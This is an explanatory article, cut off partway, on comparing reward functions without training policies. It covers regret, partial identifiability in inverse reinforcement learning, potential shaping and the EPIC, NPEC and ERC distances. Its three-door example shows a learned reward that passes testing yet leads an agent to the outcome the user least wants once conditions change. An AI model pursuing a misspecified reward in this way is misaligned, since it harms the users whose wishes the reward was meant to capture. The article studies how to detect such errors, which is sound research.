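# Measuring the distance between reward functions without training a policy, and whether that distance should be symmetric

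## Reward functions, regret and the need for a distance

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program or a robot, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The designer specifies the task with a reward function, a rule that assigns a numerical reward to each step the agent takes. This rule is easy to write for a board game but not for considerate driving, so researchers often learn the reward function from people's demonstrations or their choices between recorded behaviours. The learned function is an estimate, and researchers need to know how far off it is. A reward pseudometric measures how much two reward functions differ without training an agent on either.

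### Decision processes, return and regret

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities τ(s' | s, a) of reaching state s' after action a in state s. It also has a reward function R(s, a, s') and a discount factor γ, usually between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

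The example throughout this section is a robot in a hall with three doors, leading to rooms A, B and C. It has one action for each door, and once it enters a room it stays there. Its user wants it in A, would accept B and does not want it in C. The true reward, which represents what the user wants, is 3 for entering A, 2 for entering B, 0 for entering C, and 0 afterwards.

The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards, Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁). With γ = 0.9, a reward of 3 at t = 2 adds 2.43 to the return. A policy π fixes the probability of each action in each state, and J_R(π) is its average return under the reward R. An optimal policy maximizes J_R. In the hall, the optimal policy is to take door A.

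Two different computations use a reward function. Policy evaluation takes one given policy and works out its return. Policy optimisation searches through all policies for the best one. Regret needs both. If π_R is optimal for the true reward R, and π_R̂ is optimal for a learned reward R̂, then the regret of relying on R̂ is

J_R(π_R) − J_R(π_R̂).

Suppose the learned reward assigns 1 to A, 5 to B and 0 to C. The robot goes to B, which is truly worth 2, when it could have had 3, so the regret is 1. The learned value of 5 determines which door the robot chooses but isn't used to calculate the regret. Because the two rewards play different roles in the formula, the fuller name "directed regret" is useful. A learned reward may also have several optimal policies. If it is zero everywhere, all policies are optimal for it, and the regret can be anything from 0 to 3 depending on which door the robot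 takes. Theorists therefore usually bound the worst case.

A learned reward can lead to an optimal policy and still be wrong about how much better one policy is than another. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) therefore assigns a separate loss to each use of a reward. For planning, the loss is the regret above. For comparing two given policies, it is the error in the difference between their returns. If the learned reward is 6, 4 and 0 for the three rooms, the robot still goes to A and has no regret, but the estimated advantage of A over B is 2 when the true advantage is 1.

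### Why the same behaviour fits many rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses an agent's behaviour to infer the reward function that the agent is presumably pursuing. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes a well-known early application to helicopter flight. Researchers recovered an expert operator's preferences over 24 features of the flying from recorded data, then used the resulting reward to train a remotely controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres.

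Different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, treated this as a key issue and called it degeneracy. Suppose a demonstrator always walks into room A, and the true rewards for rooms A, B and C are 3, 2 and 0. Rewards of 300, 200 and 0 would also explain this behaviour, and so would 3, 0 and 2, which ranks B and C in the wrong order. Even a reward of zero everywhere would explain it, because every behaviour is then optimal. Lazzati and Metelli call the set of all rewards that explain the behaviour the feasible set. For an optimal demonstrator with policy π_E, it contains every reward R for which J_R(π_E) equals the highest return that any policy can reach.

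In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) find that even infinite data of the same kind only partially identifies the reward, because no number of demonstrations can separate two rewards that produce exactly the same demonstrations. They consider this ambiguity harmless if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use.

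The size of the feasible set depends on what the IRL method assumes about the demonstrator. A perfectly optimal demonstrator reveals the least, because someone who always picks A never shows how B compares with C. A demonstrator who makes mistakes reveals more. One common assumption, Boltzmann rationality, is that the agent picks action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(β Q*(s, a)), where Q*(s, a) is the best return still available after that action and β sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. With β = 1, the agent would enter A in 70.5% of runs, B in 25.9% and C in 3.5%. Because it enters B more often than C, B must have the higher reward, which rules out the candidate 3, 0, 2.

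Even here some freedom remains. For a related type of agent, one that earns a bonus for acting randomly and has a fixed number of steps, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes out the whole feasible set:

rₜ(s, a) = log πₜ(a | s) + νₜ(s) − γ E[νₜ₊₁(s')].

Here ν is any function of state and time that is zero at the final step. Each choice of ν gives another reward that explains the observed policy exactly, so the reward has about one free parameter for every state at every step.

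Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for both kinds of noisy demonstrator, every reward in the feasible set ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. For optimal demonstrators who reveal all their optimal actions, the rewards in the feasible set share the same optimal policies but do not generally agree on the order of the others, except in an environment with one state and two actions. These results are reassuring, but they require that the demonstrator behave as the method assumes, which people do not, and that the learned reward be used only in the environment where the method learned it. Lazzati and Metelli add that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and treat it as the true one. Someone therefore has to check how wrong that reward is.

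### Training on the learned reward, scoring with the true one

The usual way to check a learned reward is to train a policy on it and score that policy with the true reward. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this practice is still widely used. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls it the rollout method, where a rollout is one recorded run of a policy. The method is appealing because it measures what people care about, but it often takes a lot of computation, since every learned reward needs its own training run.

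A low score may mean that the reward is wrong, or that the reward is right but the training algorithm failed to find a good policy for it. Gleave and colleagues call the second case a false negative. Yu and colleagues similarly object that the scores depend on the choice of optimisation algorithm and on randomness in the environment as well as on the reward.

The other fault is worse because a good score hides it. The three rooms are based on an example from Gleave and colleagues, in which a user prefers A to B to C, but the agent learns to rank them A, C, B. As long as the agent can reach A, it goes there and the test shows no fault. If A can't be reached once the agent is in use, the agent heads for C, the state the user likes least. In the hall, with learned values of 3, 0 and 2 for A, B and C, the regret is 0 while door A is open. When the door is locked, the regret rises to 2, the largest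 loss the two remaining rooms allow. The reward is the same in both cases, but the test covered only the first.

In robotics too, the score of an estimated reward function can depend on the environment. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, consider a robot that carries dishes around a kitchen, where a good score in one kitchen gives no direct information about the score in another. They also simulate a robot that plans curved paths and trades path length against jerkiness. The user gives each of these two features a weight of 0.5. One estimate of the weights is 0.4 and 0.6, and the other is 0.6 and 0.4. On the first course, the user loses 0.08 in reward under the first estimate and 0.52 under the second, so the first looks clearly better. With the goal in a different place, the user loses 0.17 under the first estimate and nothing under the second.

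They also prove that if the training score is even slightly below perfect, there are test tasks on which the robot may collect almost none of the reward it could have had. Such cases can be rare, so their experiments with randomly drawn weights are also useful. The average correlation between training and test scores was 0.44 for a navigation task, 0.48 for a driving simulation and 0.80 for a robot arm that serves drinks. The training score therefore gives some information about the test score, but how much depends heavily on the task.

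Measuring the distance between reward functions avoids the training run but still requires a reward to compare against, and outside benchmarks nobody has the true reward written down. Gleave and colleagues suggest two ways around this. Benchmark builders can fit a stand-in reward to a large set of human data and measure other rewards against it. If that isn't possible, researchers can measure the distances among several learned rewards and look for clusters, since a result that several methods reach separately is more likely to be correct.

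### Why plain subtraction fails

The simplest distance treats each reward function as a list of numbers, one for each transition, and takes the L2 distance between the lists, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. This gives bad answers even in the hall. Counting only the three transitions into rooms, the true reward (3, 2, 0) is 3.61 away from its double (6, 4, 0), which gives the robot the same order of preference over the rooms. It is only 2.83 away from (3, 0, 2), which sends the robot to C when A is shut, so the dangerous reward is the better estimate by L2 distance.

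Skalse and Abate describe the general problem, which is that the L2 distance between two rewards does not reliably reflect how similarly they order policies. A reward R and a multiple c·R order all policies the same way for any positive c, but the L2 distance between them grows without limit as c grows. The rewards ε·R and −ε·R order policies in opposite ways, but the distance between them approaches zero as ε does.

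Comparing the parameters of a reward, where it has any, has a related problem. In the path-planning example, both estimates make the same angle with the user's weights (a cosine of 0.98), but one has over six times the cost of the other on the first course. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that the loss of reward can be unlimited at any cosine below 1. This is because the best path can stay the same over a range of weights and then jump, for example to the other side of an obstacle.

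### Changes that do not affect the best policy

A useful distance has to ignore differences that make no difference to behaviour. Three kinds matter for what follows.

Positive scaling multiplies the reward, and therefore the return of every policy, by a constant c > 0, so the best policy stays best. Some work fixes the scale in advance. For instance, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) allows only non-negative rewards that sum to one.

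Potential shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward, where the potential Φ is any bounded function that assigns a number to each state. (If the task has terminal states, Φ must be zero there.) Shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal, because the added terms cancel along a run. After discounting, the γΦ(s') added at one step cancels the −Φ(s') added at the next. Over an infinite run, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent's actions don't affect it. Suppose γ = 0.9, and give room C a potential of 10 and everywhere else 0. The robot now gets a bonus of 9 for entering C, but it loses 1 on every later step it spends there. The discounted sum of those losses is 9, so the return for choosing C is still 0. Adding the same constant to every step is a special case of shaping, with a constant potential.

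Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced this transformation and traced some well-known bugs in hand-made bonuses to bonuses that do not come from a potential. In the hall, such a bug arises if the robot receives the 9 without the later losses, because it then goes straight to C. As Gleave and colleagues report the paper's result, potential shaping is the only safe addition if the environment is unknown. For any other added term, there is some reward and some set of transition probabilities for which no old optimal policy remains optimal.

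S'-redistribution moves reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping the average for each state and action the same. Expected return depends only on those averages, so it does not change. Suppose the floor in the hall is slippery, so that the robot aiming for A ends up in B one time in ten. The average reward for that action is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9. If, for this action, the reward for reaching A falls from 3 to 1 and the reward for slipping into B rises from 2 to 20, the average is still 2.9 and the robot still aims for A. Transitions that never happen can have any reward, because they contribute nothing to the average.

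Scaling and shaping preserve the optimal policies under any transition probabilities, provided γ is the same, but S'-redistribution is guaranteed to preserve them only under the probabilities used in the average. If the floor is dried so that the robot always reaches the room it aims for, the altered reward gives 1 for A and 2 for B, so the robot will go to B.

Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards put all policies in the same order in a given environment exactly when some combination of these three transformations turns one into the other. Sharing only the optimal policies is a weaker condition. For example, the rewards (3, 2, 0) and (3, 0, 2) have the same best policy while door A is open, but no combination of the three transformations turns one into the other, because they rank B and C differently.

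### Metrics and their weaker relatives

Mathematicians have several names for functions that behave roughly like a distance. The functions below are all non-negative and give zero between an object and itself, but they differ in which other conditions they must satisfy.

| Name | Zero only between identical objects | Symmetry: d(x, y) = d(y, x) | Triangle inequality: d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z) |
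|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | Required | Required | Required |
| Pseudometric | Not required | Required | Required |
| Quasimetric | Usually required | Not required | Required |
| Premetric | Not required | Not required | Not required |

Straight-line distance on a map is a metric. Walking time in hilly country is a quasimetric, because walking uphill takes longer than walking back down, but a detour through a third place is still never quicker than the fastest route.

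A metric is too strict for rewards because it would have to put some distance between (3, 2, 0) and (6, 4, 0), although they are the same instruction to the robot. Gleave and colleagues chose a pseudometric for EPIC, the first distance of this kind, because a pseudometric allows zero distance between equivalent rewards while keeping symmetry and the triangle inequality. Regret is a premetric because it is never negative and is zero when the learned reward is the true one, but its formula does not guarantee the same value when the two rewards are swapped.

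## How the EPIC distance is computed

EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, compares two reward functions in two steps. It first canonicalises each reward, converting it into a standard form that potential shaping does not change. It then uses a correlation to measure how closely the two standard forms agree, regardless of scale. The distance is therefore zero between rewards that differ only by scaling and shaping. The standard form does not use transition probabilities, so EPIC does not in general ignore S'-redistribution, which depends on them.

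### Removing the shaping

For each transition, the canonical form of a reward R is

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') − E[R(s, A, S')] + γE[R(s', A, S')] − γE[R(S, A, S')].

The lower-case s, a and s' are the given transition. The capitals S and S' are random states drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and A is a random action drawn from a fixed distribution over actions. For example, E[R(s, A, S')] is the average reward for taking a random action in s and arriving in a random state.

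Shaping R with a potential Φ adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for the transition. The three averages remove this term as follows.

- **−E[R(s, A, S')]** cancels −Φ(s). Every reward for leaving s contains −Φ(s), so their average does too, and subtracting the average takes it out.
- **γE[R(s', A, S')]** cancels γΦ(s'). The average reward for leaving s' contains −Φ(s'), and multiplying by γ gives the right amount.
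- **−γE[R(S, A, S')]** cleans up. The other two averages also bring in the potential of the random next state, which leaves (γ² − γ)E[Φ(S')] behind. This term adds −γ²E[Φ(S')] + γE[Φ(S)], and the total is zero because S and S' have the same distribution.

Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, point out that the last cancellation depends on S and S' having the same distribution. Otherwise, γE[Φ(S)] − γE[Φ(S')] remains. If this remainder is the same for every transition, it doesn't affect the distance, because adding a constant doesn't change the correlation in the second step. With incomplete data, the remainder can vary between transitions and so change the distance.

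Gleave and colleagues explain that the canonical reward is a shaped and shifted version of R, chosen so that the mean reward for leaving any state is zero. The shaping potential is, up to a constant, the average reward for leaving each state under R.

A case with two states, x and y, and one action is small enough to work by hand. Let γ be 0.9 and all the random draws be uniform. The reward R is 1 for entering y and 0 otherwise. Shaping it with Φ(x) = 0 and Φ(y) = 5 gives a reward R' that looks quite different from R.

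| Transition | R | R' | C(R) | C(R') |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x to x | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| x to y | 1 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| y to x | 0 | −5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| y to y | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

To get the entry for C(R') from x to y, take the averages first. Under R' the mean reward for leaving x is 2.75, the mean for leaving y is −2.25, and the mean over all four transitions is 0.25. The canonical value is then 5.5 + 0.9 × (−2.25) − 2.75 − 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.5. The other entries follow in the same way, and the two canonical forms are identical. (With a single action there is nothing for an agent to decide, so the example illustrates only the arithmetic.)

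Shaping cancels whichever distributions S and A are drawn from, but the choice determines how much an error in one reward value affects the others. Gleave and colleagues prove that if the reward for one transition changes by δ, the adjustment that canonicalisation makes to any transition changes by at most δ(1 + γp)qp', where p, q and p' are the probabilities of drawing the altered transition's starting state, action and next state. In the two-state example, an error of 1 can shift the adjustment by 0.725. With 100 equally likely states and four equally likely actions, the same error can shift it by at most about 0.0025. Gleave and colleagues therefore favour distributions that spread their weight widely, although the first version of their paper allows less weight on states known to be unreachable.

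### Measuring the disagreement

The second step needs a coverage distribution, which sets how much weight each transition gets in the comparison. Let ρ be the Pearson correlation between the two canonical rewards under this distribution, which is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. The EPIC distance is

D(R₁, R₂) = √((1 − ρ)/2).

Multiplying either reward by a positive number leaves ρ unchanged, so scale does not affect the distance. The distance runs from 0, when the canonical rewards rise and fall in exact proportion (ρ = 1), to 1, when one is a negative multiple of the other (ρ = −1). Uncorrelated rewards have a distance of √½, or about 0.71, so a result of 0.7 is no better than chance. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which uses EPIC to follow rewards through successive redesigns, also gives about 0.7 as the score for unrelated rewards.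 Near 0, the square root magnifies small disagreements, so a correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.1, and 0.9 gives 0.22.

In the two-state example, correlating R with R' without canonicalisation gives ρ = 0.74 and a distance of 0.36. With canonicalisation the distance is 0, which is correct because the two rewards are equivalent. The correlation step also fixes the problem with plain subtraction in the three-door hall. Computed over the three room rewards alone, the Pearson distance from (3, 2, 0) to its double is 0, and the distance to the dangerous (3, 0, 2) is 0.65.

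The EPIC distance is undefined if either canonical reward is constant, because a constant reward has zero standard deviation and the correlation divides by it. EPIC therefore cannot compare any reward with the all-zero reward, which inverse reinforcement learning cannot rule out from optimal behaviour alone.

Canonicalisation changes very little when a reward depends only on the state. For example, the canonical form of R in the table is R minus 0.5. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) skips this step and computes the Pearson distance directly between predicted and true rewards. This shortcut works only when both rewards depend only on the state. For R and R', it would give the misleading 0.36.

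*Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies the full method to reward functions that are vision-language models, which take images and text as input. Fine-tuning reduced their EPIC distance from the true reward in every environment tested. Shaping cannot change this distance, so the result suggests that the reward itself improved.

### Estimating the distance from samples

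In a small environment, a program can compute the averages exactly by going through every transition. For larger environments, Gleave and colleagues estimate the averages from two batches of samples.

1. Draw a batch of transitions (s, a, s') from the coverage distribution.
2. Draw a second batch of pairs, each consisting of a state x and an action u, from the distributions used for canonicalisation.
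3. For each transition in the first batch, start with R(s, a, s'), add γ times the mean of R(s', u, x) over the second batch, and subtract the mean of R(s, u, x). Leave out the overall average, which is the same for every transition and so has no effect on ρ.
4. Do this for both rewards, compute ρ over the first batch, and convert it to a distance.

The amount of computation grows with the product of the two batch sizes. One timing test covered 25 comparisons among five reward functions in PointMass, a simple task in which an agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach the origin. With 4,096 samples in each batch and three repetitions, EPIC took 17 seconds, and the widest 95% confidence interval was 0.023. With 32,768 samples and 30 repetitions, it took 1 hour and 52 minutes, and the widest interval was about 0.006.

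Training policies on the same rewards would have taken a little over 4 hours. This estimate is based on one 16-minute training run and corresponds to three runs for each of the five rewards. The quick version of EPIC is more than 800 times faster than training, but the high-precision version is only about twice as fast. The quick version is usually precise enough because the distances of interest are often several tenths.

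EPIC also needs fewer samples from the environment than training a policy does, but it evaluates the reward function far more often. At the larger batch size, one estimate uses 65,536 environment samples and about a billion reward values, whereas a single training run took a million environment steps. That many reward values are easy to compute if the reward is a formula or a small neural network, but infeasible to collect if a person has to judge each one.

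Yu and colleagues recommend distances of this kind particularly for datasets that already contain the true rewards, because nobody then has to train a policy. However, the third step of the procedure requires rewards for combinations of s, u and x that the dataset may not contain and the environment may not allow.

### Choosing the coverage distribution

The coverage distribution is the main choice left to the user, and it can change the distance a great deal. In the two-state example, R is 1 for entering y. A second reward is 1 for changing state and 0 for staying put. The two rewards are equal on every transition out of x and differ on every transition out of y. With uniform coverage, their correlation is 0 and the distance is 0.71. The distance drops to 0.32 if 90% of the weight is on transitions out of x, and to 0 if all of it is. If 90% is on transitions out of y, the distance rises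 to 0.95.

Each of these figures is correct for a different set of transitions. To learn how a reward will behave in some setting, a user therefore needs a coverage distribution that resembles what the agent will encounter there, including states it reaches by acting unexpectedly.

Gleave and colleagues' rule of thumb is that overly narrow coverage makes rewards look more similar than they are, because differences outside it are ignored. Overly broad coverage makes them look less similar, because it counts differences on transitions that will never matter. In their experiments, they used uniform coverage of states and actions for a small grid, and for larger tasks they mostly used transitions recorded from a policy that acts at random. They took the distributions for canonicalisation from the same data.

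When the distance is computed from recorded data, transitions that were impossible where the data came from get no weight, even if they are possible where the robot will work. Gleave and colleagues warn that the rewards for these transitions can then take any value without affecting the distance. They add that the rollout method has the same limitation, since any test that treats the reward as a black box is informative only about the transitions it visits.

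### Two rival distances

No earlier method compared reward functions directly, so Gleave and colleagues designed two other methods to compare with EPIC. They evaluated all three using five criteria that they also devised.

| Criterion | EPIC | NPEC | ERC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a pseudometric | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ignores scaling and shaping | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is cheap to estimate accurately | Yes | No | Yes |
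| Predicts how well trained policies do | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is robust to the choice of coverage distribution | Yes | No | Not very |

NPEC, short for Nearest Point in Equivalence Class, is based on the smallest difference between R₂ and any reward that scaling and shaping can make out of R₁. Only R₁ is adjusted, because scaling both rewards towards zero would make the difference between any pair vanish. The result therefore depends on the scale of R₂, so NPEC divides it by the result for an all-zero R₁, which puts the final figure between 0 and 1.

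NPEC can be asymmetric because it adjusts only one of the two rewards. Gleave and colleagues' counterexample has two states, no discounting, and a coverage distribution containing only transitions that stay in the same state, so shaping has no effect. R₁ is 0 in one state and 2 in the other, and R₂ is 1 in both. The example measures closeness by the average absolute difference. Halving R₁ gives 0 and 1, which differ from R₂ by 0.5 on average, and no other scaling does better. In the opposite direction, every positive multiple of R₂ differs from R₁ by at least 1 on average. The divisor is 1 in both directions, so NPEC is 0.5 from R₁ to R₂ and 1 from R₂ to R₁.

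This asymmetry comes from NPEC's use of the average absolute difference to measure closeness, and is unrelated to the different roles of a learned and a true reward. If NPEC used the root-mean-square difference instead, the same two rewards would be 0.71 apart in both directions.

NPEC is hard to compute accurately outside small environments, because it requires searching for the best potential by gradient descent, adjusting a neural network step by step, and the search may stop short of the best answer. In PointMass, NPEC's estimate for one pair of equivalent rewards was 0.58, while EPIC correctly gave less than 0.001. In two harder simulations, of a running robot and a hopping robot, NPEC estimates often exceeded 1, although the true value cannot. The 25 comparisons in PointMass took over 8 hours according to the paper's table of run times (its main text gives 31 hours), and the widest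 confidence interval was 0.32.

Episode Return Correlation (ERC) is simpler. It records a set of episodes, computes each episode's return under both rewards, and applies the Pearson distance to the two lists of returns. Researchers were already plotting such returns against each other, and ERC quantifies that comparison. It took 23 minutes for the PointMass comparisons.

ERC's weakness is that shaping can change the distance it gives. Over a long discounted episode, shaping changes the return by −Φ(s₀), where Φ is the potential and s₀ is the starting state. If every episode starts in the same state, this change is constant and doesn't affect the correlation. If the starting state varies, shaping can change the distance to almost any value between 0 and 1. Suppose half the episodes start in one state and half in another, and someone adds the same large potential at one of them to both rewards.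 The starting state then accounts for most of the variation in both lists of returns, so the correlation approaches 1 and the distance approaches 0, however different the original rewards were. If the potential has opposite signs for the two rewards, the distance approaches 1. In PointMass, where the starting state is random, ERC gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards.

ERC can still detect similarities between rewards that EPIC misses. The hopping robot's rewards were for running or backflips, either forwards or backwards. EPIC put the running and backflip rewards about 0.71 apart regardless of direction, while ERC gave a smaller distance when the direction was the same. Gleave and colleagues accept that this sensitivity to direction and ERC's simplicity may make it attractive in some circumstances, but advise against using it alone.

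NPEC and ERC also depend more on the coverage distribution than EPIC does. In a maze task, Gleave and colleagues compared two learned rewards with the true reward, one learned by IRL and the other from preferences. With data from a random policy, the IRL reward's NPEC distance from the true reward was 96 times the preference reward's. With data from an expert policy, this ratio was only 2. The same change of policy reduced the ratio from 22 to about 1.5 for ERC and from about 8 to 5 for EPIC.

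### Why a pseudometric

A premetric such as NPEC also meets the requirement that equivalent rewards have zero distance, so the case for a pseudometric depends on symmetry and the triangle inequality. Gleave and colleagues argue in detail only for the triangle inequality.

EPIC satisfies the triangle inequality because it is proportional to a straight-line distance. If one shifts and rescales each canonical reward to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the EPIC distance is half the root-mean-square difference between the results. The triangle inequality depends on the square root in the formula. Solo (2019), in *Pearson Distance is not a Distance*, shows that the simpler and widely used 1 − ρ violates it. In one case covered by the proof, X and Y each have a correlation of 0.71 with Z but only 0.25 with each other. Under 1 − ρ, the distance from X to Y is 0.75, but the distances from X to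 Z and from Z to Y add up to only 0.59. Under the EPIC formula, the distance from X to Y is 0.61 and the other two add up to 0.77.

Solo is concerned with clustering. Grouping X, Y and Z because X and Y are both close to Z makes sense only if X and Y must then be fairly close to each other. The same applies to several learned rewards when there is no true reward to compare them with. If two of them are each within 0.1 of a third, the triangle inequality guarantees that they are within 0.2 of each other.

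Gleave and colleagues are more interested in cost. Suppose the true reward R is expensive to evaluate, perhaps because a person has to rate each transition, and there are many learned rewards to check. One can query R a limited number of times, fit a cheap stand-in R_P to the answers, and establish that the stand-in is within some small distance ε of R. For any learned reward R̂,

D(R̂, R) ≤ D(R̂, R_P) + ε.

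If ε is 0.05 and a learned reward is 0.10 from the stand-in, it is at most 0.15 from the true reward. All later comparisons use only the stand-in, so the heavy computation happens once. This suits benchmarks, which may take a lot of work to build but have to be quick to use.

The upper limit of 0.15 would also hold for a quasimetric, which satisfies the triangle inequality but need not be symmetric, provided that ε measured the distance from the stand-in to the true reward. The lower limit, which puts the learned reward in the example at least 0.05 from the true one, uses the distance in the opposite direction, from the true reward to the stand-in. A symmetric distance makes the two equal, so one measurement of ε covers both limits, and two learned rewards are certain to be in the right order if their distances from the stand-in differ by more than 2ε. With an asymmetric distance, the benchmark's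 builders would have to measure the stand-in's error in both directions.

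## What a small EPIC distance tells you

A small EPIC distance is useful if it means a policy trained on the learned reward will also do well under the true one. Gleave and colleagues prove a theorem to this effect and test the idea in simulations. The constant in the theorem is usually too large for the theorem to settle a practical case, so most of the evidence for using EPIC comes from experiments.

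### The regret theorem

The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1. Let R be the true reward, R̂ the learned reward, and π_R and π_R̂ policies that are optimal for them. Suppose there is a number K such that, at every time step, neither policy makes any transition with more than K times the probability that the coverage distribution gives it. Then

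J_R(π_R) − J_R(π_R̂) ≤ 16 K ‖R‖ D(R, R̂) / (1 − γ).

The left side is the directed regret and D is the EPIC distance. K measures how much the coverage distribution under-represents the transitions the two policies make. If a policy is certain to make a particular transition at some step, and the coverage distribution gives that transition a probability of 1 in 50, K must be at least 50. ‖R‖ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward, so the bound is in the same units as the regret. The factor 1/(1 − γ) increases with how far ahead the agent looks. It is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

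With uniform coverage, K is at most the number of states squared times the number of actions. The hall with three doors has four states and three actions, so K is 48. If transitions that can't happen have a reward of 0, ‖R‖ is 0.90, and with γ = 0.9 the regret is at most about 6,900 times the EPIC distance. But no policy in the hall can have a regret above 3, so the theorem is informative only when the distance is below about 0.0004, which corresponds to a correlation of more than 0.9999996. Leaving impossible transitions out of the coverage distribution would cut K from 48 to 12, but the distance would still have to be very small for the theorem to be informative.

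The theorem guarantees that regret shrinks to zero as the distance does, in a fixed environment with fixed coverage. It gives no guarantee in the other direction, because two rewards can be far apart and still produce no regret. Gleave and colleagues point out that no reward distance could rule this out in every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies earn the same return and regret is always zero. The later STARC distances bound regret from above and below in a known environment, where regret is measured relative to the range of available returns. The STARC paper proves that EPIC satisfies neither bound.

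### Why the bound holds

Like the proof of the triangle inequality, this proof starts by standardising both rewards. Here that means canonicalising each reward and dividing it by its root-mean-square size. The root-mean-square difference between the standardised rewards is 2D. The average absolute difference is never larger than the root-mean-square difference, so the standardised rewards differ by at most 2D on average under the coverage distribution.

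At each step, either optimal policy makes any given transition at most K times as often as it occurs under the coverage distribution, so the two rewards differ by at most 2KD on average at that step. With discounting, these differences add up to at most e = 2KD/(1 − γ) over all steps, so the policy's returns under the two rewards differ by at most e.

An agent that optimises the learned reward can overrate the policy it picks and underrate the truly best one. Each error is at most e, so the agent loses at most 2e, or 4KD/(1 − γ). This bound must then be converted to the original units. Shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return, so it doesn't affect the difference between two policies. Canonicalisation combines four terms, none with a root-mean-square size above that of the original reward, so it can make the reward at most four times as large. Multiplying this factor of 4 by the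 4 already in the bound gives the 16 in the theorem.

Most of this argument is about policy evaluation, because it limits how much the two rewards can disagree about the return of a given policy. This disagreement is the same whichever reward comes first, so a symmetric distance can bound regret even though regret is not symmetric. Swapping the rewards bounds the regret in the opposite direction, with the same distance but with ‖R̂‖ in place of ‖R‖. The bound therefore can't show which direction has the larger regret, except through the sizes of the rewards.

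The published proof has a small gap. It requires the canonical rewards to average zero under the coverage distribution, but Gleave and colleagues show this only when state, action and next state are drawn independently. These aren't independent in recorded data, because the next state depends on the state and action. The gap looks repairable by subtracting the average, which is a kind of shaping and so doesn't change which policies are optimal. But the size of the true reward may then have to be measured under more than one distribution.

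In continuous spaces there may be no suitable K. An optimal policy can follow a path so thin that the coverage distribution gives it zero probability, and changing the rewards on that path would not affect the distance. Gleave and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that rewards don't change abruptly between neighbouring transitions. Their bound for continuous spaces has an extra term, based on how far probability must move to turn the coverage distribution into the policy's distribution, and this term does not shrink with the EPIC distance. A separate proof shows that regret still goes to zero as the EPIC distance does under stronger conditions, chiefly that coverage leaves out no region of the space.

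### When the environment changes

EPIC does not use transition probabilities, and the proof works for any of them. The same distance therefore gives a regret bound in every environment with the same states, actions and discount factor, as long as some K exists for the policies that are optimal there. With uniform coverage, the limit on K given above holds for all transition probabilities.

With narrow coverage, the guarantee can stop applying when the environment changes. Suppose all the data, including the data for canonicalisation, comes from a demonstrator who always walks into room A. The rewards (3, 2, 0) and (3, 0, 2) agree on every transition between the hall and room A, so the EPIC distance between them is 0. If door A is then locked, the regret is 2. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the agent now enters B or C, which have zero probability under the coverage distribution,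 so no K satisfies the theorem's condition.

The bound is tightest when the coverage distribution resembles the transitions the two optimal policies produce. But finding those policies requires training on both rewards, which the distance was meant to avoid, and the future environment may not be known. Gleave and colleagues therefore advise covering all plausible transitions. Broad coverage raises K somewhat, but it reduces the risk of missing a transition, which can remove the guarantee altogether.

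### Tests on hand-designed rewards

Gleave and colleagues first compared rewards whose relationship they already knew. In a three-by-three grid, the reward called Dense looks nothing like the one called Sparse but is a scaled and shaped version of it. EPIC correctly gave a distance of 0. In PointMass, EPIC gave near-zero distances for two pairs of equivalent rewards, one pair with a penalty for acceleration and one without. EPIC ignores scaling and shaping by construction, so the PointMass result mainly shows that the estimate from samples is accurate.

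Path and Cliff, which are 0.27 apart, are a more informative pair in the grid. When every move succeeds, both have the same optimal policy, so a rollout test could wrongly treat them as equivalent. If the agent sometimes slips, the optimal policy for Cliff takes the top row instead of the middle one, accepting a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of a fall, which has a penalty of 4. The EPIC distance is 0.27 whether or not the agent slips. It reflects a difference that matters on a slippery grid, but it can't show whether the grid is slippery.

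### Learned rewards in the maze

The main experiment used PointMaze, a simulation in which a point mass must get round a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned four rewards from data that they generated with the true reward:

- one by regression, fitting the reward directly to labelled transitions;
- one from preferences between short stretches of behaviour;
- two by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a reward and an imitating policy together. One AIRL reward depended only on the state, and the other also on the action.

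They also designed a fifth reward, Mirage, to make the distances misleading. It is identical to the true reward except near a spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal.

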